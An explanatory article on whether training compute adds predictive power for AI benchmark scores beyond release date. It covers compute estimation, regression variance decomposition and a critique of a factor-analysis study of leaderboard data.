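# Does training compute predict frontier AI benchmark scores beyond what release date already predicts?

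## What are training compute and release date, and why do they rise together?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Release date is the day the model became available. Researchers use both to predict a model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, describes models' general capabilities as strongly correlated with both training compute and release date. Among the leading models, however, compute and date also correlate strongly with each other. A chart of scores against compute and a chart of scores against date may therefore show the same trend.

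Epoch AI's charts show benchmark scores rising with both training compute and release date. Above roughly 10²⁴ operations, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, rises by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in training compute. On MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a collection of competition problems, the increase is about 17 points, but the data are much noisier. The trend over time looks just as strong. The best score on Epoch's index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

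The compute charts also show that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 score above older models with the same training compute. Epoch's data includes three models that help separate the effects of compute and date. Meta released two of them, Llama 3-8B and Llama 3-70B, on the same day in April 2024. The larger one had about eleven times the compute and solved 22% of the MATH Level 5 problems, against 8% for the smaller, a gap that release date cannot explain. Five months later Alibaba released the third, Qwen2.5-72B, which solved 58% with almost exactly the compute of Llama 3-70B, so the amount of compute cannot explain the improvement. At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 36-point gain from compute alone would have taken more than a hundred times as much. These cases are hand-picked, though, and in most comparisons between leading models of different years,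 both compute and date differ.

### How researchers measure compute

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Some developers publish the total for a training run. For the rest, Epoch AI's *Estimation* page sets out a way to count it. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

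training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which agrees with the figure in Meta's paper. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those active parameters. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses 21 billion for each token, so the estimate for training it on 8.1 trillion tokens is about 10²⁴ FLOP.

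A second method uses the hardware, multiplying the chips' running time by their peak speed and by the fraction of that peak they reached, typically 30–50% in large runs. For Llama 3-70B, the two methods give 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch recorded a value in between. Many leading models, including OpenAI's o1, have no compute estimate, so they do not appear in the compute charts.

Analysts then take the logarithm of compute. One reason is the spread: in Epoch's data the compute behind the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, and on an ordinary axis all but the newest would sit on top of one another near zero. The other reason is the empirical regularity that researchers call a scaling law. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which compares the contributions of scale, time and individual developers, builds its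 regressions on the power-law form of that law:

log(error) = a + b × log(compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same factor, 10ᵇ, where b is negative. If b were −0.1, the error would fall by about a fifth between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, and by about another fifth between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, although the later step takes a hundred times as many additional operations. Powers of ten are therefore the natural unit for comparing models' training compute.

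### How researchers measure performance

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right, and it has a floor and a ceiling. Random guessing earns 25% on a four-option test, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that errors in the benchmark can keep even a perfect model below 100%. In Epoch's GPQA Diamond data, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP scored little or no better than chance, and some scored below it because they got the answer format wrong. Llama 3.1-405B scored 51%. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, four more such increases would take the score to 99%, and a fifth could add at most one point.

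A straight line can therefore describe only the middle of the range, so researchers often fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, instead. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, with about 7,000 model checkpoints and six benchmarks. They estimated a score near the top of what models achieve at each level of pre-training compute, fitting the curves to earlier models and checking them against later ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the proportion of later models under the curve stayed within 2% of the expected proportion, but in mathematical reasoning the attainable score kept rising with time. The effect of release date at a given level of compute therefore depends partly on the benchmark.

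Another way to deal with the ceiling is to convert scores to log-odds. For a score p, written as a fraction, the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), using the natural logarithm. A score of 50% becomes 0. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while going from 89% to 99% adds 2.50, because it removes ten of every eleven remaining errors. The scale has no upper limit, so a steady gain in capability need not flatten out as the score nears 100%. The conversion doesn't correct for the guessing floor unless the analyst first subtracts the score expected from guessing.

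Single benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so comparisons over longer periods need a capability index, which is one number per model estimated from its results on many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. In the formula given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected log-odds on a benchmark equal α × (C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that differs between benchmarks. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should therefore score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the scores, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The formula doesn't use release date or compute, so it doesn't build in a correlation with either. The index does inherit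 the faults of its benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that it can overrate models whose developers optimised for particular tests.

### Why compute follows the calendar at the frontier

A frontier model is one at or near the best performance available when it came out, but studies define the group differently. For the trend in its index, Epoch AI counts the models that had the highest score on the day of their release. For trends in compute, Epoch's *Data on AI Models* page counts the models in the top ten by training compute at release, and some of Epoch's analyses use the top five. Defining frontier models by compute automatically strengthens the link between compute and release date, because a model qualifies only if its compute is large for its time, and the threshold rises as developers train larger models.

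Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. That is 0.7 powers of ten a year, or a tenfold increase about every 17 months. On a logarithmic axis, growth by a constant factor each year is a straight line against time. If every frontier model lay exactly on that line, compute would be the date in other units, and no statistical method could separate their effects.

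Real models lie fairly close to this trend. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and calculated the compute that growth of 4 or 5 times a year would imply for later record-holders. This gave 1 × 10²⁵ or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's release date in March 2023, against an estimated 2 × 10²⁵, and 4 × 10²⁵ or 8 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra's that December, against an estimated 5 × 10²⁵. Extending the same growth rates to July 2025, when Grok 4 was released, gives between 3.6 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, used about 5 × 10²⁶. With these growth rates, someone who knew only the release dates could have guessed the compute of all three models to within a factor of about two.

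Training compute rises steadily over time because of the economics of training. Epoch AI split the growth in frontier compute since 2018 into three parts. Each year, developers used about 1.7 times as many chips per run, ran them for about 1.5 times as long, and had chips about 1.4 times as fast. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Epoch estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.5 times as much performance each year. Multiplied together, these rates come close to the fivefold annual growth in compute. Developers also cannot skip ahead, because the next generation of chips is not yet on sale and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

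Over the same years, developers also found better training methods, assembled better data and learned to get more out of a model after its initial training. Release date is a proxy for all of these improvements and, at the frontier, for compute too, which makes the slopes in Epoch's charts hard to interpret. On GPQA Diamond, multiplying 12 points per tenfold increase in compute by 0.7 powers of ten a year gives about 8 points a year. Some of that gain probably comes from better methods rather than scale, because the models with more compute in that chart also tend to be newer. A slope against date likewise includes whatever the extra compute contributed. The same overlap affects *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of what AI benchmarks measure in common. Later models are also larger, so the analysis probably divides between date and compute some variation that either could explain.

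### Why the link is weaker across all models

Developers release small models as well as large ones. On one day in July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which score about 115, 125 and 129 on Epoch's index. New small models come out every year because they are cheap to run. In a dataset that includes them, a recent release date no longer implies a large amount of compute.

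Epoch's study of compute growth gives a rough measure of the difference. Epoch fitted an exponential trend to training compute and tested it on held-out models. The mean squared error was 2.96 for all notable language models since 2017 (those that were highly cited, record-setting, historically important or widely used) and 0.51, about a sixth as much, for the ten largest at any given time. The error for the top ten is lower partly because the selection excludes small models that would fall far below the trend line.

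The correlation between compute and date also depends on the span of dates in the sample. Frontier compute grows by 0.7 powers of ten a year, which is less than the gap between Llama 3-8B and Llama 3-70B, released on the same day. Differences in size between models can therefore hide the trend in a sample covering one year. Over six years the trend adds up to about four powers of ten, so compute and date will look strongly correlated even if the sample includes many small models. Two studies can report quite different correlations without either being wrong.

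### Prediction and cause

The overlap between training compute and release date raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The predictive question is whether knowing a model's training compute improves our guess at its score when we already know its release date. The causal question is how much higher the score would have been if the same developer had trained the same kind of model on the same day with ten times the compute.

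Whether compute improves predictions from release date and whether it causes higher scores are separate questions, and the answer can be yes to either one and no to the other. Suppose every frontier model lay exactly on the fivefold growth line and all progress came from scale. Compute would then cause the whole gain but add nothing to a prediction from release date, because compute could be calculated from the date. Now suppose the companies with the largest clusters also employ the best researchers and hold the best data. Compute would then improve predictions among models of the same date even if extra operations did little by themselves, because the models with more compute would tend to come from the stronger companies. A regression on existing models can directly test whether compute improves predictions, but testing whether it causes higher scores requires cases in which compute changed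 while the methods, the data and the developer stayed the same.

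## What does it mean for one predictor to add explanatory power to another?

Multiple regression fits one outcome to several predictors at once, so it can test whether training compute improves a prediction that already uses release date. Suppose, for example, that across a set of AI models, benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.70 with release date and 0.65 with the logarithm of training compute, and that the two predictors have a correlation of 0.80 with each other. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relation, and a correlation of 1 means every point lies on a rising straight line.

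A linear regression chooses the coefficients that make the sum of its squared errors as small as possible. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the regression accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean score)

A regression that does no better than guessing the mean score for every model has an R² of 0, and one that makes no errors has an R² of 1. With a single predictor, R² is the square of the correlation. Date alone therefore explains 0.70² = 49% of the variation, and compute alone explains 0.65² = 42.25%. Adding the two figures would give 91%, which counts their overlap twice. If a and b are the two predictors' correlations with the score and r is their correlation with each other, the R² of the joint regression is

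R² = (a² + b² − 2abr) / (1 − r²)

In the example this is (0.49 + 0.4225 − 0.728) / 0.36 = 0.5125. Date and compute together explain 51.25% of the variation, barely more than date alone.

### How the explained variation divides

Incremental R² is the rise in R² when a predictor is added to a regression that already contains the other. Compute's increment, or unique part, is 51.25 − 49 = 2.25 percentage points, and date's is 51.25 − 42.25 = 9 points. The remaining 40 points are the shared variance, which either predictor could account for alone.

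A large shared part is common in observational data. *The edge orientation entropy of natural scenes* predicted which images infants look at longest from a property of the images and adults' ratings of them. The two predictors' unique parts were 14 and 12 points, and their shared part was 49.

Despite its name, "shared variance" can be negative, because it is calculated by subtraction. Suppose that newer models tended to use slightly less compute, giving a date-compute correlation of −0.2, while both predictors had a correlation of 0.5 with the score. Each trend would partly hide the other. Date and compute would each explain 25% of the variance in scores on their own but 62.5% together, so the shared part would be 25 + 25 − 62.5 = −12.5 percentage points. *Emotion and expertise*, a study of how musically trained listeners judge emotion, reports a negative shared part in real data, of about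 −2 points for two of its three musical cues.

The shared part also makes each predictor's credit depend on which one enters the regression first. If compute enters first, it gets 42 points and date adds 9. If date enters first, it gets 49 points and compute adds 2. The final regression has the same coefficients and predictions either way.

Partial R² uses a different denominator: the variation that the first predictor left unexplained. Date leaves 51% unexplained, and compute removes 2.25 points of that, so its partial R² is 2.25/51 = 4.4%. This is the square of the partial correlation, which Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, calculates from the three ordinary correlations:

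partial correlation = (b − ar) / √((1 − a²)(1 − r²)) = 0.09 / 0.43 = 0.21

A paper that reports 4.4% and one that reports 2.25 points may have found exactly the same thing.

### Why a small increment can accompany a substantial coefficient

A regression also gives each predictor a coefficient, which is the difference in predicted score for a one-unit difference in that predictor when the other stays the same. To compare predictors with different units, analysts often express all the variables in standard deviations. The two standardised coefficients then satisfy two equations:

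date coefficient + r × compute coefficient = a

r × date coefficient + compute coefficient = b

The first equation splits date's correlation with the score into date's own coefficient and the part due to its correlation with compute. The second does the same for compute. Solving them gives coefficients of 0.50 for date and (b − ar)/(1 − r²) = 0.09/0.36 = 0.25 for compute. Compute's simple correlation of 0.65 with the score is therefore the sum of 0.25 from its own coefficient and 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 from its correlation with date.

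That coefficient is easier to interpret in benchmark units. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and compute has a standard deviation of one power of ten. A regression on compute alone would associate a tenfold increase in compute with 13 more percentage points of accuracy. With date in the regression, the difference falls to 5 percentage points. That is still a noticeable gap between two models released on the same day, even though adding compute raised R² by only 2.25 percentage points.

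The increment is small because date already predicts most of the differences in compute. In a linear regression, as Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, show, the increment depends on the squared coefficient and on how much of the predictor's variation the other predictors leave over. For standardised variables:

incremental R² = coefficient² × (1 − r²) = 0.0625 × 0.36 = 0.0225

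If the coefficient stayed at 0.25, the increment would be 6.25 points if date and compute were uncorrelated, 0.6 points at a correlation of 0.95, and zero at a correlation of 1. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) calls this dependence on correlation "correlation bias" and points out that the correlation changes the precision of an estimated coefficient but not the quantity it estimates. A study restricted to frontier models, whose compute closely tracks release date, could therefore find a much smaller increment than a study of all models, even if a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to the same gain in both.

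### Residualising: comparing models with their release dates

A two-step procedure also gives the coefficient of 0.25. The analyst first regresses compute on release date and keeps the residuals, which measure how far each model's compute is above or below the amount predicted from its date. Two models released on the same day, such as Llama 3-8B and Llama 3-70B, keep their full elevenfold gap in compute, because the regression subtracts the same amount from both. The analyst then regresses the scores on these residuals.

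By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the slope in the second step equals compute's coefficient in the regression with both predictors. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) stresses that the analyst must residualise the predictor but not necessarily the outcome. Removing the date trend from the scores as well leaves the slope at 0.25 but raises R² from 2.25% to 4.4%, because the analyst is now explaining only the variation that date left over. Residualising only compute therefore gives the incremental R² from the previous calculation, and residualising both compute and scores gives the partial R².

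The reverse shortcut, removing the date trend from the scores but not from compute, gives the wrong slope. In the example, it gives b − ar = 0.09 instead of 0.25. Detrending the scores attributes to date everything date can predict, including whatever the growth in compute contributed, while compute still contains its date trend.

*The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) traces the result to a 1907 paper by the statistician Udny Yule and emphasises that it is pure linear algebra, with no assumptions about how the data arose. The result therefore holds in any dataset, but for the same reason it cannot show that extra compute caused the higher score of a model trained with more compute than its release date predicts.

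### Small effect or small sample?

An F test compares the increment with the variation that remains unexplained, allowing for the number of models n:

F = incremental R² / ((1 − R²) / (n − 3))

The 3 is the number of coefficients in the regression (a constant, date and compute). With 58 models, F = 0.0225 / (0.4875/55) ≈ 2.5. If compute added nothing, chance would produce an F at least this large about 12% of the time, so the result misses the usual 5% threshold, which here requires an F of about 4. With the same correlations, the result would become significant at about 90 models. With 809 models, F would be about 37, too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

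The phrase "compute adds little beyond date" can therefore describe either an inconclusive result or a modest association. In the benchmark units used above, the 95% confidence interval with 58 models runs from about −1 to 11 percentage points of accuracy for each tenfold increase in compute. That range is consistent with no effect and with an effect more than twice the estimate. With 809 models, the interval is about 3 to 7, which establishes a modest association. Both intervals assume that the models' errors are independent. Variants of one base model tend to have similar errors, so the 809 entries may carry much less information than 809 independent models would.

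Collinearity, the strong correlation between date and compute, widens the interval further. The variance inflation factor measures by how much:

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − r²) = 1 / 0.36 ≈ 2.8

The variance of the estimated compute coefficient is 2.8 times what it would be if release date and compute were uncorrelated and the unexplained variation were the same. Its standard error is therefore about 1.7 times as large, and the analyst needs 2.8 times as many models to reach the same precision. At a date-compute correlation of 0.95, the variance factor rises from 2.8 to about 10.

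A small change in compute's correlation with the score can even reverse the coefficient's sign. The coefficient is positive only when that correlation exceeds ar, which is 0.56. If the correlation were 0.60 instead of 0.65, the coefficient would drop from 0.25 to 0.11, and at 0.55 it would be slightly negative, even though compute and scores still rose together. Ding treats such reversals as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation changes direction once the analysis accounts for another variable. Noise in the compute figures can lower compute's correlation with the score, and with it the coefficient.

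### How Shapley values divide the shared part

Readers often want one number for each predictor, and the numbers should add up to R². The Shapley decomposition provides them by averaging a predictor's increment over every possible order of entry. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, trace the method to a 1980 textbook by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. Later statisticians recognised it as the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. With ten predictors it requires 1,024 regressions, one for each subset, but with two there are only two orders:

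- Date: (49 + 9) / 2 = 29 points
- Compute: (42.25 + 2.25) / 2 = 22.25 points

Each predictor ends up with its unique part plus 20 points, half of the shared 40.

The scores give no reason to prefer an equal split to any other. They yield four values of R² (0% for no predictors, 49% for date, 42.25% for compute and 51.25% for both), which different rules can turn into different shares. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, compares the Shapley method with proportional marginal variance decomposition. Both average over orders, but the second gives more weight to orders in which the stronger predictor enters first. In the example, it gives the order that begins with date a weight of 80%, so date receives 41 points and compute 10.25.

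| Rule | Date | Compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered first | 49 | 42.25 | 91.25 |
| Entered last | 9 | 2.25 | 11.25 |
| Shapley | 29 | 22.25 | 51.25 |
| Proportional | 41 | 10.25 | 51.25 |

Both methods whose shares add up to the full R² have defenders. The proportional method assigns nothing to a predictor whose coefficient is zero, whereas the Shapley method may assign it a substantial share. If compute's correlation with the score were exactly 0.56, its coefficient would be zero and date alone would predict the score as well as both together. The Shapley method would still assign compute almost 16 of the 49 points.

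Grömping argues that giving credit to a predictor with a zero coefficient can be reasonable when nobody knows the causal structure. A variable that affects the outcome only by changing the other predictors will have a coefficient of zero in the full regression, even though it influences the outcome. For example, if the passage of time raised AI models' scores only by making more compute affordable, release date would have a coefficient of zero although time was driving all the progress. In a different causal structure, a predictor with a zero coefficient might be only a by-product of the real cause and deserve no credit. The same regression can fit both structures, so Grömping regards the more even Shapley shares as a precaution against choosing the wrong one.

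Verdinelli and Wasserman are less sympathetic to Shapley values. They question why a measure of importance should depend on regressions that leave out important predictors, and why importance should add up at all. They also find a Shapley value hard to interpret, whereas an increment is the predictive accuracy lost by dropping a predictor. But two perfectly correlated predictors both have an increment of zero, even when they jointly explain everything. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) treats the Shapley and proportional methods as alternative measures of a predictor's contribution to fit. A researcher may choose an equal split because it is simple and symmetrical, but that choice is a convention, including in the Shapley shares published for language models.

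### Fit, prediction and cause

All the R² figures so far measure in-sample fit, meaning how well the regression describes the models used to estimate it. In-sample R² cannot fall when an analyst adds a predictor, even a useless one. With 58 models, adding a column of random numbers to a regression on release date would raise R² by about 0.9 points on average, a sizeable fraction of the 2.25 points that compute adds. With 809 models, the average rise would be about 0.06 points.

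Out-of-sample prediction accuracy is how well the regression predicts scores for models that were not used to fit it. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, warns that researchers often assume that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. One check is to leave out each AI model in turn, fit the regression to the rest and predict the missing score. Ding shows that each error then equals the ordinary residual divided by one minus the observation's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how unusual its predictor values are. Average leverage is the number of coefficients divided by the number of observations. In the example, adding compute reduces the typical in-sample error by about 2%. If every model had average leverage, adding compute would reduce the leave-one-out error by only about 0.5% with the example's 58 models, but by close to 2% with 809.

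Leaving out models at random is still an easier test than forecasting next year's releases, which lie beyond the range of the data. Collinearity does little harm to such a forecast as long as compute keeps following its trend over time, because the regression can misjudge how much each predictor contributes and still predict the score accurately. Those separate contributions matter when a model's compute departs from the trend. For a model trained with ten times the compute that its release date predicts, the regression with both predictors forecasts a score 5 percentage points higher than the regression on date alone.

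Causal attribution requires assumptions that cannot be tested with R². The coefficient of 0.25 measures the effect of compute only if models with more compute than expected for their release dates have no other advantage that raises scores. Suppose this is true, and that the passage of time raises compute and both raise scores. Date's total effect is then 0.70, of which 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 passes through compute, so compute accounts for 29% of the progress over time. Its share of the explained variation is 43% by the Shapley method and 4% by its increment to R², so neither method gives the causal share even when the regression coefficients are correct.

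A change in policy or economics can also change the shares without changing any predictor's effect. Grömping notes that an intervention on one predictor may change its correlation with the others. If a chip shortage held every developer's compute at the same level for several years, compute would explain none of the differences in score among models from those years, although a tenfold increase might still raise a model's score by as much as before.

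## Does compute add anything to release date on a current leaderboard?

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted the benchmark scores of recent AI models for release date, and then for release date and training compute together. Adding compute made the effect of the adjustment smaller, and Zhu concluded that compute adds little once date is known. The comparison is a robustness check in a paper about whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure something different from academic tests. Zhu's statistic suits that question, but it does not measure how much compute improves a prediction based on release date.

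### The leaderboard and its first factor

The scores come from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model through the same tests. Zhu saved its leaderboard on 6 July 2026, when it listed 548 configurations. A configuration is one base model at one reasoning or effort setting, so one model can fill several rows. Zhu kept the 421 configurations that had scores on at least eight of thirteen well-covered benchmarks, and used twelve of those benchmarks in the main analysis. The twelve range from GPQA Diamond to GDPval, which rates models by head-to-head comparisons of their work on professional tasks. Three of the four economic benchmarks had scores for only 112 to 121 of the configurations, and the main results use only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve.

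Models that do well on one of these benchmarks usually do well on the others. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.79. Factor analysis describes such a pattern with a few unobserved variables, called factors:

score on a benchmark = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + … + a part specific to that benchmark

Each benchmark has its own loadings, and each model has its own value on every factor. If scores are in standard deviations and the factors are uncorrelated, a loading is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor. A loading of 0.8 means that the factor accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variation in that benchmark. Summing a factor's squared loadings over the twelve benchmarks gives its total contribution, out of a possible 12 units. Zhu extracted three factors, with totals of 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32. Together they make up the common variance, 10.45 units, and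 the first factor's share of it is

7.79 / 10.45 = 74.5%

The other 1.55 units are specific to single benchmarks.

Release date is a good predictor of general performance on this leaderboard. First-factor scores rise with date, and an S-shaped curve accounts for about half of their variation (R² = 0.505), slightly more than a straight line does (0.477). Zhu gives no comparable R² for compute, alone or together with date.

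### What adjusting for release date changed

Zhu next removed the linear trend with release date from each benchmark's scores, rescaled the residuals to a variance of one and fitted the three factors again. The first factor's share would stay at 74.5% if it were unrelated to date, and would collapse if it were only a shared time trend. It fell to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. Zhu then repeated the calculation on random resamples of the models (a bootstrap), which gave a 95% interval for the drop of −5.3 to 32.7 points. Because that interval includes zero, the data from the 96 configurations don't establish that adjusting for date lowers the share.

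A smaller dataset shows a similar change. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) adjusted 19 models' scores on five older benchmarks for release date, which accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. Krakauer measured generality by the share of variation captured by the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures the most. Adjusting for date reduced that share from 90% to 77% and the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71. Krakauer points out that a sample spanning several generations inflates these correlations, because later models generally score higher on all the benchmarks. The benchmarks still correlated strongly after the adjustment, so the time trend was only part of what they had in common, but Krakauer did not test whether compute explained any of the rest.

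### What adding compute changed

Zhu found training-compute figures for 58 configurations in Epoch AI's data on notable models. Within this group, adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and the logarithm of compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu's explanation is that later models are also larger and that the two predictors "split their shared variance". Zhu infers that compute adds little beyond date.

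The variance that date and compute share cannot explain this result, because adjusting for either one removes it. If compute contained almost no information beyond date, adjusting for both would leave almost the same residuals as adjusting for date alone, and the drop in the first factor's share would stay close to 16.5 points. Instead, the share was 7.2 points higher with compute in the adjustment than without it.

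The drop can shrink because the first factor's share is a ratio, so it also depends on how the other factors change. The smaller drop doesn't mean that date and compute together explained less than date alone, since adding a predictor cannot lower R².

Suppose that after adjusting for date the three factors carry 6, 3 and 1 units of common variance, so that the first has a share of 60%. Compute might then remove variance in several ways:

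| What compute removes | Units left | First factor's share | Remaining common variance explained by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6, 3, 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 1.5 units from the first factor | 4.5, 3, 1 | 53% | 15% |
| 1.5 units from the second factor | 6, 1.5, 1 | 71% | 15% |
| Half of every factor | 3, 1.5, 0.5 | 60% | 50% |

Removing 1.5 units from the second factor raises the first factor's share to 71%, even though compute has explained 15% of the variance that date left over. Suppose the factors carried 14, 3 and 1 units before any adjustment, so that the first factor's share started at 78%. Adjusting for date would lower the share by 18 points, and adjusting for both date and compute would lower it by only 7. Zhu found this same pattern, and here it occurs even though compute explains a good deal that date doesn't. If compute instead halves every factor, the share doesn't change,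 although compute explains half of the variance that date left over.

The example leaves out the rescaling step, which hides even more of the predictors' effect. After each adjustment, Zhu resets every benchmark's variance to one, whether the predictors removed 5% of it or 70%. The factor analysis then starts from twelve units of variance again, so the share does not reflect how much the predictors explained.

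Zhu asked how much one general factor dominates the others after an adjustment, and the statistic measures that. But the 58-configuration result is compatible with compute adding nothing, a little or a lot to a prediction based on release date.

### How much the share moves for other reasons

The 7.2-point difference may also be noise. Zhu reports no interval for either drop on the 58 configurations. The interval for the date drop on the 96 is 38 points wide, and if uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an interval on the 58 would be about 49 points wide. The difference between the two drops could be more precise than either drop, because both come from the same models and share much of the same sampling error. Measuring that precision would require bootstrapping the difference.

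Zhu's check for duplicate models better shows how fragile the share is. The analysis plan called for one row per base model, which leaves 89 rows with all twelve scores, compared with 96 in the main analysis. The first factor's share before any adjustment is then 90.2% instead of 74.5%, and the drop after adjusting for date is 24.1 points instead of 14.9. Leaving out seven rows therefore changed the share by 15.7 points, more than adjusting for date did in the main analysis. It changed the date drop by 9.2 points, more than adding compute did in the smaller group.

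This fragility arises partly because the data support only one factor. When Zhu compared the observed factors with factors from random numbers, only the first stood out. But a single factor always accounts for 100% of the common variance, before and after every adjustment, so Zhu extracted three factors to calculate the first one's share. The paper acknowledges this, although its own rule retains only one factor. The denominator therefore includes two factors that Zhu's test could not distinguish from chance.

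The split between the first and second factors is also partly arbitrary. The first principal component of the twelve benchmarks accounts for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance, and the second for only 0.91. Yet the second factor accounts for 2.34 units. At least 1.4 of these must belong to the general pattern that the first principal component captures, and a slightly different sample could have assigned them to the first factor. Zhu acknowledges that the data only weakly determine the first factor's direction. In the paper's prediction test, the first factor alone accounts for 11% of the variation in held-out economic benchmarks, while a plain average of the other benchmarks accounts for 77%.

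Repeated base models also make it harder to compare date and compute as predictors. Two settings of one model share a release date and training compute, so neither predictor can explain the difference in their scores, and the extra row adds no new combination of date and compute.

### Has the variable to control for moved from scale to date?

Zhu also concludes that the right variable to control for "has moved with the field", from scale in earlier studies of benchmark scores to, apparently, release date on current frontier models. The earlier studies do show that larger models score higher, but they measured size by parameter count, not training compute, and did not compare it with release date.

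In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analyzed scores on twelve tests from Hugging Face's public leaderboard. They cut 3,862 entries to 591 by removing near-duplicates. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the scores. Among the 577 models in their size analysis, that factor had an ordinary correlation of 0.54 with parameter count and a rank correlation of 0.62. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

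Release dates varied so little in that sample that they were unlikely to predict scores as well as size. In the pool of 2,415 models from which Ilić and Gignac drew the 591, the median model had been on the leaderboard for 147 days, and the ages of the middle half spanned only 99 days. The models' sizes ranged from about 100 million parameters to more than 80 billion. When size varies by a factor of several hundred and date by a few months, size will be the stronger predictor even if methods are improving quickly. Ilić and Gignac list the use of a single predictor among their study's limitations.

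*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used a later version of the same leaderboard, with 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning and language tasks. Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve of each task's score against the logarithm of parameter count. Size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. Removing these fitted values lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so three quarters of it remained among models of comparable size. Zhu adapted this procedure for the date adjustment by replacing size with date.

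The associations in the two studies are about equally strong. Parameter count accounts for 47% of the variation in first-factor scores in Kearns's data, and date accounts for about 50% in Zhu's. Kearns calls the dominant factor a proxy for scale, while Zhu finds that it tracks release date. Kearns did not adjust for date, so some of the apparent effect of size could come from newer models being larger or better made. Zhu included compute, but only through a statistic that cannot show what compute adds to date.

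A change in the first factor's share would not settle the matter either. Zhu decided in advance that a drop of at least 15 points would indicate a substantial date effect, partly because Kearns seemed to report that correcting for size lowered the share from 72% to 41%. Zhu's appendix withdraws that reading. Kearns obtained 72% from the raw scores and 41% after converting them to a form of log-odds. The 41% appears whether or not the model includes size, so the conversion caused the drop. In Zhu's data, a similar conversion raised the share from 74.5% to 91.8%. The two studies extracted different numbers of factors from different benchmarks, so their shares are not comparable.

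Analysts may have switched from size to date because developers of most frontier models no longer publish parameter counts, which is the reason Zhu gives for using release date. An analyst without data on size will control for date whether or not size still matters. Zhang and colleagues also found a stable relation between compute and attainable score on four of six benchmarks, which is evidence against the idea that date has generally replaced scale as a predictor.

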